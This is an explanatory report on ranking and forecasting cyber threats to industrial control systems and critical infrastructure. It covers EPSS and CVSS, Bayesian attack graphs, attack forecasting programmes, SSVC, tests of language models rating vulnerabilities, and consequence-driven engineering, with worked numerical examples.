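The study found that the systems ranked the flaws differently. EPSS rankings matched fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.77) with those of IronMiner, a Lockheed Martin product that also looks for signs of exploitation, but only moderately with those of CVSS. The study didn't check any of the scores against later attacks on such a network, and some of its contributors work for the company that sells IronMiner.

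It also found that scores from versions 2 and 3 of CVSS differed by 1.5 points on average for the same flaw, and by as much as 5.7. This is a particular problem for plants with old equipment, whose software may have flaws that analysts scored only under version 2. Sorting these together with newer flaws can put them in the wrong order.

### Attacks that need no exploit

Some attacks on industrial equipment don't depend on a catalogued flaw. Older control protocols, such as the original Modbus, have no way to check who sent a command. A controller that uses one will open a valve for anyone who can reach it and send a properly formed message. Because the device is working as designed, there may be no CVE entry for this weakness, and without one it gets no CVSS or EPSS score. Even if an entry exists, the usual warning signs may be missing, because an attacker needs no special exploit code for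 EPSS to find online, and a sensor may not be able to distinguish the attack from a normal command.

A perfect ranking of software flaws would have done little to stop the attackers in Ukraine from opening the breakers, since the control system was carrying out commands it was built to accept. In Hellsten and colleagues' reconstruction from published reports, the intruders began with deceptive emails, took over the directory of user accounts, and reached the operators' control screens, from which they cut power to as many as 225,000 customers. Such a ranking would also have done little against the attacks on US water utilities in the summer of 2026, if exposed controllers and default passwords were indeed enough to carry them out.

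An operator therefore needs a separate list of weaknesses without CVE identifiers, such as controllers that accept commands from any sender, shared passwords and forgotten modems. Many of these have no patch, and the remedy is to restrict who can reach the device.

### Thirty days and the next outage

The 30-day forecast also fits poorly with maintenance in a plant, where a patch may have to wait a year for the next outage. Hellsten and colleagues extend the forecast with this formula, where *p* is the 30-day score:

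one-year probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(365/30)

A monthly score of 3% becomes about 31% over a year. The calculation assumes that the score stays constant all year, which Hellsten and colleagues call naive, and that each month is independent of the last. Converting the scores doesn't change the order of the flaws, because a higher monthly score always gives a higher yearly one, but it can change the decision about whether to wait. A 3% risk may not justify an extra shutdown, but a risk of nearly a third over the year might justify blocking access to the machine until the next shutdown.

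For industrial products, a high EPSS score is more informative than a low one. 蔡小靚 lists a flaw in a product from the automation company Rockwell with a score of 9.5%, higher than the scores of 95% of all flaws, which is a good reason to give it higher priority. A score of 0.1% for a flaw in a controller might mean that attackers have no interest in it, or only that no sensor was in place to record their attacks. Engineers could use EPSS to raise the priority of a flaw in an industrial product but never to lower it, and otherwise rank these flaws by whether an intruder can reach the device and what would happen to the plant.

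## Forecasting an intruder's next steps and future attacks

To reach a device, an intruder usually has to complete earlier steps, such as stealing an account or taking over a machine on the business network. If engineers can work out which steps are likely to come next, they know where to look and what to block. Predicting the next move of an intruder who is already inside starts from better information than forecasting who will be attacked in the future.

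### Attack graphs

*Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) defines an attack graph as a graph of all the paths an attacker may follow through a system. In a common form, each node is a machine the intruder might control and each arrow is a step from one machine to another. Engineers can build the graph from the network's layout, a record of which machines can communicate, and a scan for known flaws.

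A plain attack graph shows only what an intruder could do. A Bayesian attack graph adds the probability that the intruder takes over each node, given which of the nodes leading to it the intruder already controls.

Suppose two routes lead to the pumping-station controller at the fictional town utility, one through the contractor's modem and one through the SCADA server. Both need the contractor's account, which the intruder has stolen with probability 0.5. With the account, each route succeeds with probability 0.8, whatever happens on the other. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

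0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.48

Treating the routes as independent gives each a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and a combined chance of:

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

The second answer must be wrong, because without the account both routes fail, so the total cannot exceed 0.5.

This mistake can also lead the utility to choose the wrong defence. Removing the modem leaves one route and lowers the correct probability from 0.48 to 0.40, a reduction of 0.08. The faulty calculation puts the reduction at 0.24. Halving the chance of account theft, perhaps by requiring a second proof of identity at login, would lower the correct probability to 0.24.

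The graph can also take in new evidence during an attack. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) describes a method in which an alert that a machine may be compromised sets its node's probability to 1, and the software recalculates the other probabilities. If the utility knows that the account is stolen, the risk to the controller rises to 0.96. An alert is weaker evidence because it may be false. If only 60% of such alerts are real, the risk is 0.6 × 0.96, or about 0.58.

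The calculation becomes harder in a large network. An intruder can often attack either of two machines from the other, which creates loops that a standard Bayesian network does not allow. Exact calculation can also take a lot of time and memory. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, reduced both in tests on artificial graphs. They did not test whether real intruders follow the paths that the calculation rates as likely. The calculation will also miss any route through equipment that is not in the inventory, such as a modem.

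### Learning from past intrusions

Attack graphs describe the network but contain little about how intruders tend to behave. For that, researchers use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attackers' behaviour into tactics (what they are trying to achieve) and techniques (how they do it). MITRE released an edition for industrial control systems in 2020. According to *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025), this edition concentrates on levels 0 to 2 of the Purdue model, from field devices to local supervision.

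The simplest way to learn from sequences of techniques is a Markov model, which predicts the next technique from the current one. If 100 recorded intruders stole an account and 40 of them then logged in to another machine, the model gives that move a probability of 40%. A variable-order Markov model can use a longer history where there are enough examples. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variable-order model. It also describes a method by Kuwano and colleagues that works like a shopping site's recommendations. The method treats attacker groups as customers and techniques as products, then predicts that a group will use techniques favoured by similar groups.

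These models need records of many intrusions. A catalogue of 80 techniques has 6,400 possible ordered pairs and 512,000 ordered triples, most of which may never appear in the records of attacks on industrial plants. Developers can use the larger set of records from office networks, but these may not show what an intruder does after reaching a controller.

*KillChainGraph* (Singh, Dhanraj and Huang, 2025) uses the Enterprise edition of ATT&CK. Its models match descriptions of techniques to seven phases of an attack, and a graph links the phases into a possible path. Accurate matching is useful, but it is easier than predicting which path a real intruder will take.

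Language models can also misunderstand the sequence. *AttackSeqBench* (2025) includes a question about how an intruder probably launched a backdoor between two other steps. GPT-4o chose a technique that belongs to a different tactic. That model is now old, so the example illustrates a type of error but is weak evidence of how often current models make it. The sequence itself may also mix techniques from two intruders if both are active at once. The system in *TGCM* (2026) tries to separate them.

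Published accuracy figures for next-step prediction in real industrial intrusions are hard to find. A good test would hide the later steps of some recorded intrusions and compare the model's predictions with a simple baseline, such as always naming the technique that most often comes next. If half of all intruders follow account theft with a remote login, the baseline would be right half the time after an account theft. For now, a list of likely next steps can help an analyst decide which logs to check first, but there is little basis for estimating its error rate.

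### What the CAUSE programme achieved

Before an attack begins, there may be no traces in the target's network to analyse. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, therefore ran a programme called CAUSE (Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment) to look for warning signs elsewhere, such as on social media and hacker forums. Robert Rahmer, who managed the programme, told Daly (2019) that several kinds of signal showed promise but were weak individually.

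Rahmer expected IARPA and its evaluators to report their final analysis in March 2019. That analysis does not seem to be public, so most of the available evidence comes from the teams that built the systems.

*DARKMENTION* (Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learned rules linking posts from more than 400 hacker forums and marketplaces to later attacks on two companies. In the paper's example rule, a mention of the Debian operating system on a certain forum means a 40% to 50% chance that a company will receive a malicious email exactly three days later.

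They counted a warning as correct only if an attack of the predicted type occurred on the predicted day. Their baseline issued a random number of warnings each day, based on how many attacks had occurred on past days. DARKMENTION's average F1 score was about 45% higher than the baseline's at a defence company and 57% higher at a financial company. Adding up the results for the separate test periods gives a less favourable picture:

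| Company and period | Attacks | Correct warnings, DARKMENTION | Correct warnings, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, July–September 2017 | 113 | 41 of 174 (24%) | 21 of 73 (29%) |
| Financial, July 2016 | 33 | 14 of 40 (35%) | about 7.5 of 18 (41%) |

DARKMENTION predicted nearly twice as many attacks as the baseline, but it issued more than twice as many warnings, and a smaller share of them were correct. Much of its advantage may therefore come from warning more often. A random baseline with the same number of warnings would have been a fairer comparison.

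The attacks were also routine office incidents: malicious emails, visits to malicious websites, and malware on computers. A company that filters its email every day gains little from knowing that a malicious message will arrive on Thursday. None of these results shows that the method could predict an attack on a pumping station.

Another CAUSE team, at the University of Southern California, forecast attacks on two organisations by combining each one's attack history with signals from the web. *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks* (2018) reports that some signals improved the forecasts. However, the team used the test results to identify the best signals, which differed between the two organisations, so a third organisation could not be sure which to use.

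### Forecasting victims from the news

More recent work uses language models to read the news. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026) finds articles and podcasts relevant to an organisation and uses them to estimate whether it will suffer an incident. Network indicators alone gave an AUC of 0.775, and adding news raised it to 0.813. The news was especially informative about attacks linked to protest or sabotage, which is encouraging for infrastructure operators.

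Victims made up 42% of the 16,954 test records, so the base-rate problem applies here too. If a forecaster flagged 60% of future victims and 15% of other organisations, its precision would be about 74% in data like these, but only about 4% if 1% of organisations suffered an incident. A precision of 4% might be enough to decide which organisations to inspect first, but not to warn a utility that it is about to be attacked.

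### Signals that appeared before past attacks

*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024. The researchers searched public sources for signals that came before the attacks, such as a report on the group responsible or on the flaw it used. They also collected 12 control cases, mostly serious flaws, with no public report of operational harm within 180 days.

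Signals that appeared on or before the day of an attack had a median lead time of 23 days. The study included only attacks with at least one such signal, so it cannot show how many attacks come without warning. The researchers also searched with hindsight, knowing which group, malware or flaw to look for. A defender reading the same reports before the attack would have had to pick out the relevant one.

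Research published by security companies covered 42 of the 54 attacks and four of the 12 controls, a precision of 91%. Emeksiz and colleagues caution that this figure does not describe precision in daily use. The collection had far more attacks than controls. If there were 100 harmless cases for every attack, the same rates would give a precision of about 2%.

Advisories from ICS-CERT, a US source on flaws in industrial products, covered eight controls but only four attacks. Engineers can use them to find out what to patch, but it would be a mistake to treat each one as a sign of an imminent attack.

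### The Brier score

Some forecasts give a probability instead of a warning. A common way to score them is the Brier score, which *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) defines as the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

*N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the forecast probability of an attack, and *o* is 1 if the attack happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and forecasting 50% every time gives 0.25.

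When attacks are rare, predicting "no attack" every time scores very well. Imagine 1,000 plants, ten of which suffer an attack during the year:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% for every plant | 0.0100 |
| 1% for every plant | 0.0099 |
| 20% for 30 plants, six of which are attacked; about 0.4% for the rest | 0.0088 |

The third forecaster's list of only 30 plants includes six of the ten victims, so it would be very useful to an inspector. Yet the forecaster's score is only slightly better than that of someone who ruled out every attack. It is fairer to compare each score with that of the base-rate forecast, which here gives every plant a 1% chance of attack. The third forecaster's error is about 11% lower than that of the base-rate forecast.

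### How human forecasters did

In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 people gave a final combined forecast of 4% for such an attack on critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. No qualifying attack occurred, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.04², or 0.0016. In Good Judgment Open's *Will the US publicly accuse Iran of committing an act of cyberwar*, 58 people gave a final combined forecast of 11% for an accusation before 1 January 2026. None came, so the score was 0.0121.

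Both scores look excellent, but one outcome is not enough to tell whether 4% was a better estimate than 1% or 15%. The questions were also narrow. That summer's attacks on US water utilities did not affect the first result, because CISA's count of targeted systems covers July, which was after the deadline.

*Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) reports on a competition run with the forecasting platform Metaculus. Its larger set of questions has the same weakness, since 30 of the 31 yes/no questions resolved to "no". The organisers used a logarithmic score, on which a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 1. The crowd's median forecast averaged 0.43, and a version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records averaged 0.64. Both beat the platform's usual results.

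Someone who answered 10% to all 31 questions would have averaged about 0.75. This comparison is rough because the published averages include one more question and cover the whole time each question was open. Still, it suggests that the crowd didn't need special insight into cyberattacks to score well. Brooks and colleagues also suspected that the many "no" outcomes had helped.

AI forecasters have not been tested much better on this subject. From January to April 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament that compared bots with professional forecasters, in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. The questions covered general events, so the ranking does not show whether bots or professionals would be better at forecasting attacks on infrastructure.

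### Too few cases, and attackers who adapt

There is little data for forecasting attacks on water utilities. The collection by Emeksiz and colleagues spans 15 years but contains only three attacks on the water sector. Three cases are too few to show which utilities are most at risk, let alone when one will be attacked. The attacks of summer 2026 provide more examples, but many may be part of one wave and use the same easy method.

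As with EPSS, the forecasts are too low when operators fail to notice or report attacks. Scoring the forecasts will not reveal this error, because the same attacks are missing from the data used to score them. Records of attacks can also be inconsistent. Rahmer told Daly that subjective judgements in security operations affected how analysts classified and reported attacks, which made it hard to establish the correct answers for CAUSE. In the White Hat tournament, some questions had no clear answer because companies had stopped publishing the statistics needed to settle them.

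Attackers can also remove the signals that a forecast depends on. If forum users learn that a security company reads their posts, they can move to a private channel or post false information. Emeksiz and colleagues calculated what share of the 54 attacks they studied would still have had a public signal if certain sources disappeared. The share fell to 70% without research from security companies, and to 39% with only alerts from government response teams. The researchers argue that attackers would struggle to suppress much of the security companies' research, since it comes from investigating victims' systems.

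### When a warning prevents the attack

A forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 utilities a 20% chance of an outage from a cyberattack, and 20 would suffer one if nobody responded. The utilities tighten their defences after the warning and prevent 15 of the outages. Only five occur, so the forecast appears four times too high. Its Brier score is 0.070, which is worse than the 0.048 a rival would get for giving every utility a 5% chance, even though the 20% forecast was more useful.

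The RAND question excludes attacks that defenders block before any disruption, so a successful defence can make a sound forecast count as wrong. CAUSE avoided part of this problem by counting all the malicious attempts that the companies detected, including ones they stopped. A forecast of a malicious email could therefore still count as correct if a filter blocked the message. But if a warning leads attackers to choose another target, the company's records alone can't show whether the forecast was right.

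One way to test forecasts is to keep them sealed until the period they cover has passed. Another is to warn a randomly chosen half of the utilities and compare the two halves, which would also measure whether the warnings prevent harm. Both methods involve withholding warnings, and it would be wrong to withhold a credible warning about a town's water supply, so they suit forecasts that are still too weak to act on.

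### Preparing without a date or target

Defenders may not need to predict the day and victim of an attack to prepare for it. In December 2023, CISA and its partners issued an advisory about the ALPHV/BlackCat ransomware group's targeting of healthcare, 64 days before the attack on the US payments company Change Healthcare. A hospital supplier that read the advisory could have tested its backups without knowing when an attack would come. Similarly, a security company described the methods of the DarkSide group's affiliates 16 days before the group's attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021.

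Machine learning could make such warnings more specific to each organisation. The method in *Assessing and Prioritizing Ransomware Risk Based on Historical Victim Data* (2025) uses records of past victims to draw up a short list of ransomware groups that might threaten a particular organisation. The organisation's security team could then check its defences against those groups' usual techniques first.

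Whether a forecast of this kind is worth having depends on whether it changes a decision. A precaution pays for itself on average if:

probability of attack × share of loss prevented × loss > cost

Suppose an attack would cost a utility $2 million, and a $20,000 rehearsal of manual operation would halve that loss. The rehearsal is worthwhile if the probability of attack is above 2%. A forecast that raises the estimate from 1% to 3% changes the decision, even though an attack remains unlikely. A $500,000 precaution with the same benefit would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 50%. No forecasting system described here has been shown to support such an estimate for a plant.

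There is therefore a good argument for general warnings where preparation takes little money or effort. But a statement such as "the water sector faces a heightened threat" can never be proved wrong and gives an engineer no reason to do anything differently this month. A warning that names a group, a method and a period can be checked, provided someone also counts the warnings that no attack followed. Publishing a warning is also not enough to prevent an attack. Change Healthcare was attacked despite the advisory, and Emeksiz and colleagues measured whether signals appeared in public, not whether any defender acted on them.

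Some precautions, such as taking controllers off the public internet, need no forecast. Forecasts are more useful for choosing among the others, such as deciding which attack to rehearse first or whether to test the backups earlier than planned.

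## Ranking threats across different plants and sectors

A company that runs both power and water networks, or a government that helps several sectors, may want a single list of what to protect first. The fictional town utility has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the same engineers must cover both its office and its pumping stations.

Software can rank threats to a power grid, a water utility and a hospital by collecting the same kinds of facts about each and combining them with the same rule. But each needs its own list, because the ranking depends on local facts that many organisations have never recorded and on judgements about which harms matter most.

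### A gateway and a controller

Many ranking tools use some version of this rule:

risk = likelihood × consequence

Take an invented example in which both likelihoods refer to a successful attack at this utility within a year.

| Machine | Likelihood | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office gateway | 0.60 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Water-plant controller | 0.02 | 100 | 2.0 |

The controller ranks first even though an attack on the gateway is 30 times as likely. The controller falls to second if its consequence is below 0.6 / 0.02 = 30.

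The figure of 100 is calculated from estimates. Suppose that losing the gateway stops 250 office staff from working for an eight-hour day, which is 2,000 person-hours, and the utility assigns this a consequence of 1. Losing the controller cuts off water to 20,000 residents for ten hours, which is 200,000 person-hours, so its consequence is 100. If a crew could restore the supply by hand in two hours, the consequence would be 20, and the controller's risk would drop to 0.4, below the gateway's.

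The calculation also assumes that an hour without water is no worse than an hour of lost office work. If the utility's managers consider it twice as bad, the two-hour outage has a consequence of 40, and the controller ranks first again with a risk of 0.8. A timed drill can measure how long restoration takes, but not how bad an hour without water is compared with an hour of lost office work.

Software can at least identify where such estimates affect the ranking. If engineers put the controller's consequence between 50 and 200, the controller ranks first throughout that range, and nobody needs to refine the estimate. If they put it between 10 and 200, either machine could rank first, and a person should review both before the utility spends money on either.

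### What has to be comparable

Ranking threats across sectors requires comparable data on which assets each organisation has, how exposed they are, how likely an attack is, what harm it would do, and how long recovery would take. The entries below are illustrative.

| | Power grid | Water utility | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Relays and breakers | Controllers, pumps and valves | Scanners, infusion pumps, building controls |
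| Possible way in | Remote link to a substation | Modem at a pumping station | Supplier's maintenance connection |
| Natural measure of harm | Megawatts of demand not met | People without safe water | Patients harmed or sent elsewhere |
| What delays the harm | Spare capacity elsewhere | Water stored in tanks | Generators and manual procedures |

Inventories are the easiest of the five to standardise. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025) lists 14 high-priority fields for each device, including its manufacturer, model, protocols and location. It recommends walking through the plant as well as surveying the network. Two companies could fill in most of these fields the same way. The exception is "asset criticality", which each organisation grades by the device's importance to its own operations, safety and mission. A "high" rating may therefore mean very different amounts of harm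 at a rural water district and a national grid company.

The guidance includes sample classification schemes for oil and gas, electricity, and water, but none for hospitals. CISA developed the schemes in eight working sessions with about 14 organisations and does not present them as authoritative.

Gaps in inventories also distort comparisons, because a utility that has found its forgotten modems can look more exposed than one that has never searched for them.

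Recovery time can matter as much as the number of people affected. Hellsten and colleagues put the length of the 2015 power cut in Ukraine at about three hours. If the same customers had waited a full day, their total time without power would have been about eight times as long, even with the same security flaws and the same likelihood of attack.

Records of past attacks are also hard to compare. *Beyond Resilience* (2026) uses a collection of 10,589 publicly reported cyber events in seven sectors from January 2014 to March 2026. An analyst can use such a collection to see what kinds of attack each sector reports, but also needs the number of organisations in the sector to estimate likelihood. A sector with 500 events among 50,000 organisations has a lower rate than one with 100 events among 1,000. One of the seven categories is "utilities", which in the standard US industry classification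 covers electricity, gas and water, so the sector totals don't distinguish attacks on power grids from attacks on waterworks.

### From "somewhere" to "here"

Because an EPSS score covers exploitation anywhere, converting it to a probability for one site takes two more factors:

P(successful attack here) = P(exploited somewhere) × P(attackers try this site, if so) × P(the attempt succeeds, if they do)

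Suppose 0.60 and 0.02 had been EPSS scores for flaws in the gateway and the controller. Suppose also that attackers who exploit the gateway flaw try one installation in 20, and that one attempt in five would succeed at this utility. The probability of a successful attack on the utility through the gateway is then 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.006. Only 40 plants use the controller, so an attacker who exploits its flaw may well try four of them. If half the attempts would succeed at this utility, the probability for the controller is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.001. A successful attack is therefore six times as likely through the gateway as through the controller, although the gateway's EPSS score is 30 times as high.

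With consequences of 1 and 100, the controller still ranks first. But if it has no outside connection and only one attempt in 200 would succeed, its probability drops to 0.00001 and the controller falls to second. The operator can investigate the last factor by checking its own firewalls and connections. The middle factor depends on attackers' intentions, and there is rarely enough data to estimate it.

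Some researchers add local facts to the public scores. *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026) argues that CVSS mainly models effects on IT, and proposes an index that includes an asset's importance and network position, with weights that users can see and change. The paper also describes earlier work on industrial flaws that combined CVSS, EPSS, the KEV catalogue and features of OT. This improved prioritisation but needed a lot of manual labelling, because someone still has to specify what each machine does.

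### A decision tree instead of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) avoids multiplying uncertain numbers. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw and follows the answers through a decision tree to a recommended action. CISA (2022) published a version for US governments and critical infrastructure with these inputs:

- Exploitation: none known, public attack code, or active attacks.
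- Automatable: whether attackers can reliably automate the steps from finding targets to exploiting them.
- Technical impact: partial or total control of the vulnerable component.
- Mission and well-being: low, medium or high.

Each flaw gets one of four labels. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than usual, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible. The table shows the part of the tree for flaws under active attack.

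| Automatable | Technical impact | Low mission and well-being | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| No | Total | Track | Attend | Act |
| Yes | Partial | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

In the second row, the same flaw can be routine for one organisation and an emergency for another. Across the whole tree, raising this input from low to high changes the recommended action in 11 of the 12 combinations of the other three inputs.

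The analyst bases the mission and well-being value on two further judgements. The first is whether the component directly provides an essential function, supports one, or does neither. The second is whether an attack would do minimal, material or irreversible harm to the public. The value is high if the component directly provides an essential function or if the harm would be irreversible. Many controllers at a water utility directly provide an essential function, so they would all rate high and the tree would do little to rank one above another.

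The harm categories themselves contain value judgements. "Material" harm includes both injuries to a system's users and losses that would bankrupt several people. "Irreversible" harm includes both multiple deaths and the possible collapse of a financial system. *Dryad*, CERT/CC's online calculator for the tree, also takes into account whether staff could keep the plant operating safely during an attack, which someone who knows the plant has to judge.

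CISA does not let its analysts answer "unknown", so when they don't know, they choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. This avoids delaying decisions, but the final label looks the same whether an engineer checked the facts or guessed them.

SSVC also produces many ties. Hellsten and colleagues applied it to 659 vulnerability records from their reconstruction of the Ukrainian network, setting the mission input by each machine's position in the attack graph. SSVC rated 621 of the records "Track" and only two "Act". In Koscinski and colleagues' sample of Microsoft flaws, it instead put too many flaws in its high-priority categories. Either way, a team needs a second criterion to break the ties, as it does with tied CVSS scores.

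Hellsten and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of CVSS, EPSS and a numerical version of SSVC, with weights that add up to 1. They warn that the weights are subjective and can substantially change the ranking. CVSS runs to 10 and EPSS only to 1, so with equal weights and no rescaling, the largest possible difference in EPSS would count for no more than one point of CVSS.

### Language models that rated the inputs too high

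Answering these questions for thousands of flaws takes time, so Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do it in *Prompting the Priorities*. They gave four models 384 real flaws, using 12 prompt styles and three repeats, for 165,888 queries in total. They took the correct answers for three of the inputs from a public CISA dataset.

That dataset has no values for mission and well-being, because these depend on the organisation. The researchers therefore invented three organisations with different values: a power plant (high), a supermarket (medium) and a leisure centre (low). In each prompt, they specified which one the model was advising.

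| SSVC input | Best F1 score by any model and prompt |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.79 |
| Automatable | 0.66 |
| Technical impact | 0.65 |
| Mission and well-being | 0.43 |

The models did best on the input that public sources describe most fully and worst on the one that needs local knowledge. Some of that low score may come from the answer key, which assigned a high value to the power plant as a whole. Under CISA's definitions, a flaw in a component that supports no essential function could rate low even in a power plant.

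When Al Haddad and colleagues ran the answers through the tree, every model overrated the urgency of action more often than it underrated it. Gemini Flash 1.5 was the only model with more correct outcomes (about 22,200) than overrated ones (11,900), but it also underrated more flaws than the other models did. In the power plant scenario, all four models' exact agreement with the correct outcomes was barely better than chance, at 0.06 to 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

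Overrating every flaw by the same amount would not change a ranking based on a continuous score. But with only four labels, it puts routine flaws in the same category as urgent ones, so engineers cannot tell which are urgent.

The models were inexpensive and are now several generations old, so current models would probably interpret the technical descriptions better. Someone would still have to specify what the component does in this plant.

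Evidence on the wider task is thin. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, reviewed 23 studies, including nine on assessing known flaws and seven on deciding what to fix first. In one study, severity judgements changed depending on which other reports were in the same batch, which is a serious fault in a ranking tool. None of the 23 studies tested with human analysts whether the models' explanations were useful. Ullah and colleagues conclude that such systems should support analysts' judgement rather than replace it.

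### Starting from the outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed a method that begins at the other end. Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) starts from physical outcomes that the organisation could not accept. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, tell teams to assume that the attacker already has access, passwords, detailed knowledge of the plant and ample resources. The method has four phases:

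1. List harmful events that an attacker could cause by computer, and score their consequences.
2. Map the equipment, suppliers and procedures involved in the worst ones.
3. Work out what an attacker would need to know and do.
4. Change the engineering so that the outcome is no longer possible, or else watch for the steps identified in phase 3.

At the town utility, the fourth phase might mean fitting a mechanical float valve that stops a tank from overflowing, whatever commands an intruder sends to the controller.

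To score an event, the team gives it 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on each criterion and multiplies the points by a weight. Freeman and colleagues illustrate this with an accident at a new power plant. The control system lost power, oil pumps failed to start, and the damage to a steam turbine cost $12 million in repairs and $30 million in lost income.

| Criterion | Weight | What earns 5 points | Points in the example |
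|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | More than 1,500 MW of demand not met | 1 |
| Duration | 3 | Five days or more without full service | 5 |
| Breadth of attack | 3 | Many elements hit, recovery time unknown | 3 |
| Confidence in restored system | 2 | Owner can restore it but does not trust it | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | Definite risk that may include deaths | 1 |
| Cost | 1 | Liquidity crisis and possible bankruptcy | 3 |

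The weighted total is 38 out of a possible 70, or 54%.

Specialists from the electricity sector chose these weights, and Freeman and colleagues say that each organisation should change them to suit its priorities. The choice can reverse the order. Imagine a widespread outage that injures nobody and a local one that may kill people:

| | Area | Duration | Breadth | Confidence | Safety | Cost | Score, safety weight 2 | Score, safety weight 3 |
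|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread outage | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 60% | 56% |
| Local but deadly | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 57% | 60% |

The scores are also hard to compare between organisations. Megawatts are a poor measure of impact at a hospital. An interruption of less than a day scores only one point for duration, although a few hours could be disastrous in an intensive care unit. Cost is scored relative to the owner's finances, so the same loss may count as low for a large company and medium for a small one. Two utilities can therefore both score 54% even if the potential harm to the public differs.

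CCE sets likelihood aside, so an operator using it may spend money on defending against a spectacular attack that never comes while intruders use the office gateway every month. Its advantage is that engineers can often calculate what happens when a pump stops, whereas nobody can predict with much confidence whether a skilled attacker will choose a particular plant. It therefore makes sense to use CCE for the few outcomes that must not happen and exploitation data for the long list of other flaws.

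*Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) reports that the laboratory has run more than 35 training and security engagements with large utilities and defence installations, after a first trial at Florida Power and Light. The article is the laboratory's own account, and it calls the trial a success but reports no measured reduction in risk.

### When one failure causes another

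An organisation that scores only its own losses will underrate equipment that others depend on. A fuller score would be:

total consequence = direct consequence + Σ (chance that a dependent service fails × its consequence)

Suppose losing a power line has a direct consequence of 10 for the electricity company. The line also supplies a water plant whose failure has a consequence of 100, and the plant's backup generator fails to start one time in five. The total is 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30, three times what the electricity company would calculate by itself.

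This sum is too simple if two systems depend on each other. Power companies need communications to control their substations, and communications equipment needs power, so a failure in one system can spread to the other. A simulation can follow that spread step by step. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) uses one to compare two ways of choosing which parts of linked power and communication networks to protect. The first is based only on the layout, and gives priority to equipment with many connections or on many of the routes between other equipment. The second is based on how much protecting each item would shrink the cascade in regional outages.

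The two rankings shared 12 of their top 15 items, but only two places, including first, held the same item in both. The item in first place was a power-network node. A utility that could afford to protect 15 items would choose mostly the same ones from either ranking, but the order would matter more if it could afford only five. The benefit of protecting an item also varied by region. Protecting the top node gave the largest reduction, especially in the scenario for the Gulf Coast and Deep South.

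The simulation measures benefit by the share of network items that stay unaffected, not by the number of people or hospitals they serve. An operator would have to add that information before using the order to protect the public.

Knowing the links between sectors can make the problem much smaller. Oberhaus describes a study in which the laboratory and a gas company looked for ways an attacker could cut the gas supply enough to affect power stations. They analysed thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets. The study relied on knowledge of the pipeline that the owners of the power stations might not have had.

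Three kinds of link are likely to be missing from an operator's own data:

- Services from other companies. Freeman and colleagues let teams leave out services they don't control, such as the water supply.
- Undocumented digital suppliers. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian infrastructure operators, and those at 26 described widespread use of AI tools outside official controls. Such use can make office work depend on companies that appear in no inventory. The interviewees reported no safety-critical use.
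- Time limits. A diagram may show that a hospital has a generator without recording how many hours its fuel will last.

Organisations also have a good reason not to share this information. Freeman and colleagues warn that the documents a team collects about its key systems could give an attacker a roadmap, and documents covering several sectors would be even more useful to one. As a compromise, a water utility could tell the electricity company how many hours it can run without power, but not where its controllers are or how they connect.

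### A hospital or a factory

Better data can sometimes show that a utility doesn't have to choose which customer to protect. Suppose an attack disables two pumping stations, one supplying a hospital and the other a factory. The utility has one crew, and each repair takes six hours. The hospital has enough stored water for 24 hours, while the factory's furnaces will suffer damage after eight. The crew should repair the factory's station first, because it can then finish the hospital's by the twelfth hour and neither customer will come to harm.

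If the hospital has only eight hours of water as well, either the hospital or the factory will go without for four hours. More data can help describe the harm to each, but somebody has to decide how much factory damage is acceptable to protect patients. Most people would put the hospital first, but the choice is harder if the hospital could move its patients safely and the factory makes a medicine that other hospitals need.

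| Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Can an outsider reach this controller? | Inspection and a network survey |
| How long does restoration by hand take? | A timed drill |
| How long will the hospital's water last? | Records and a test |
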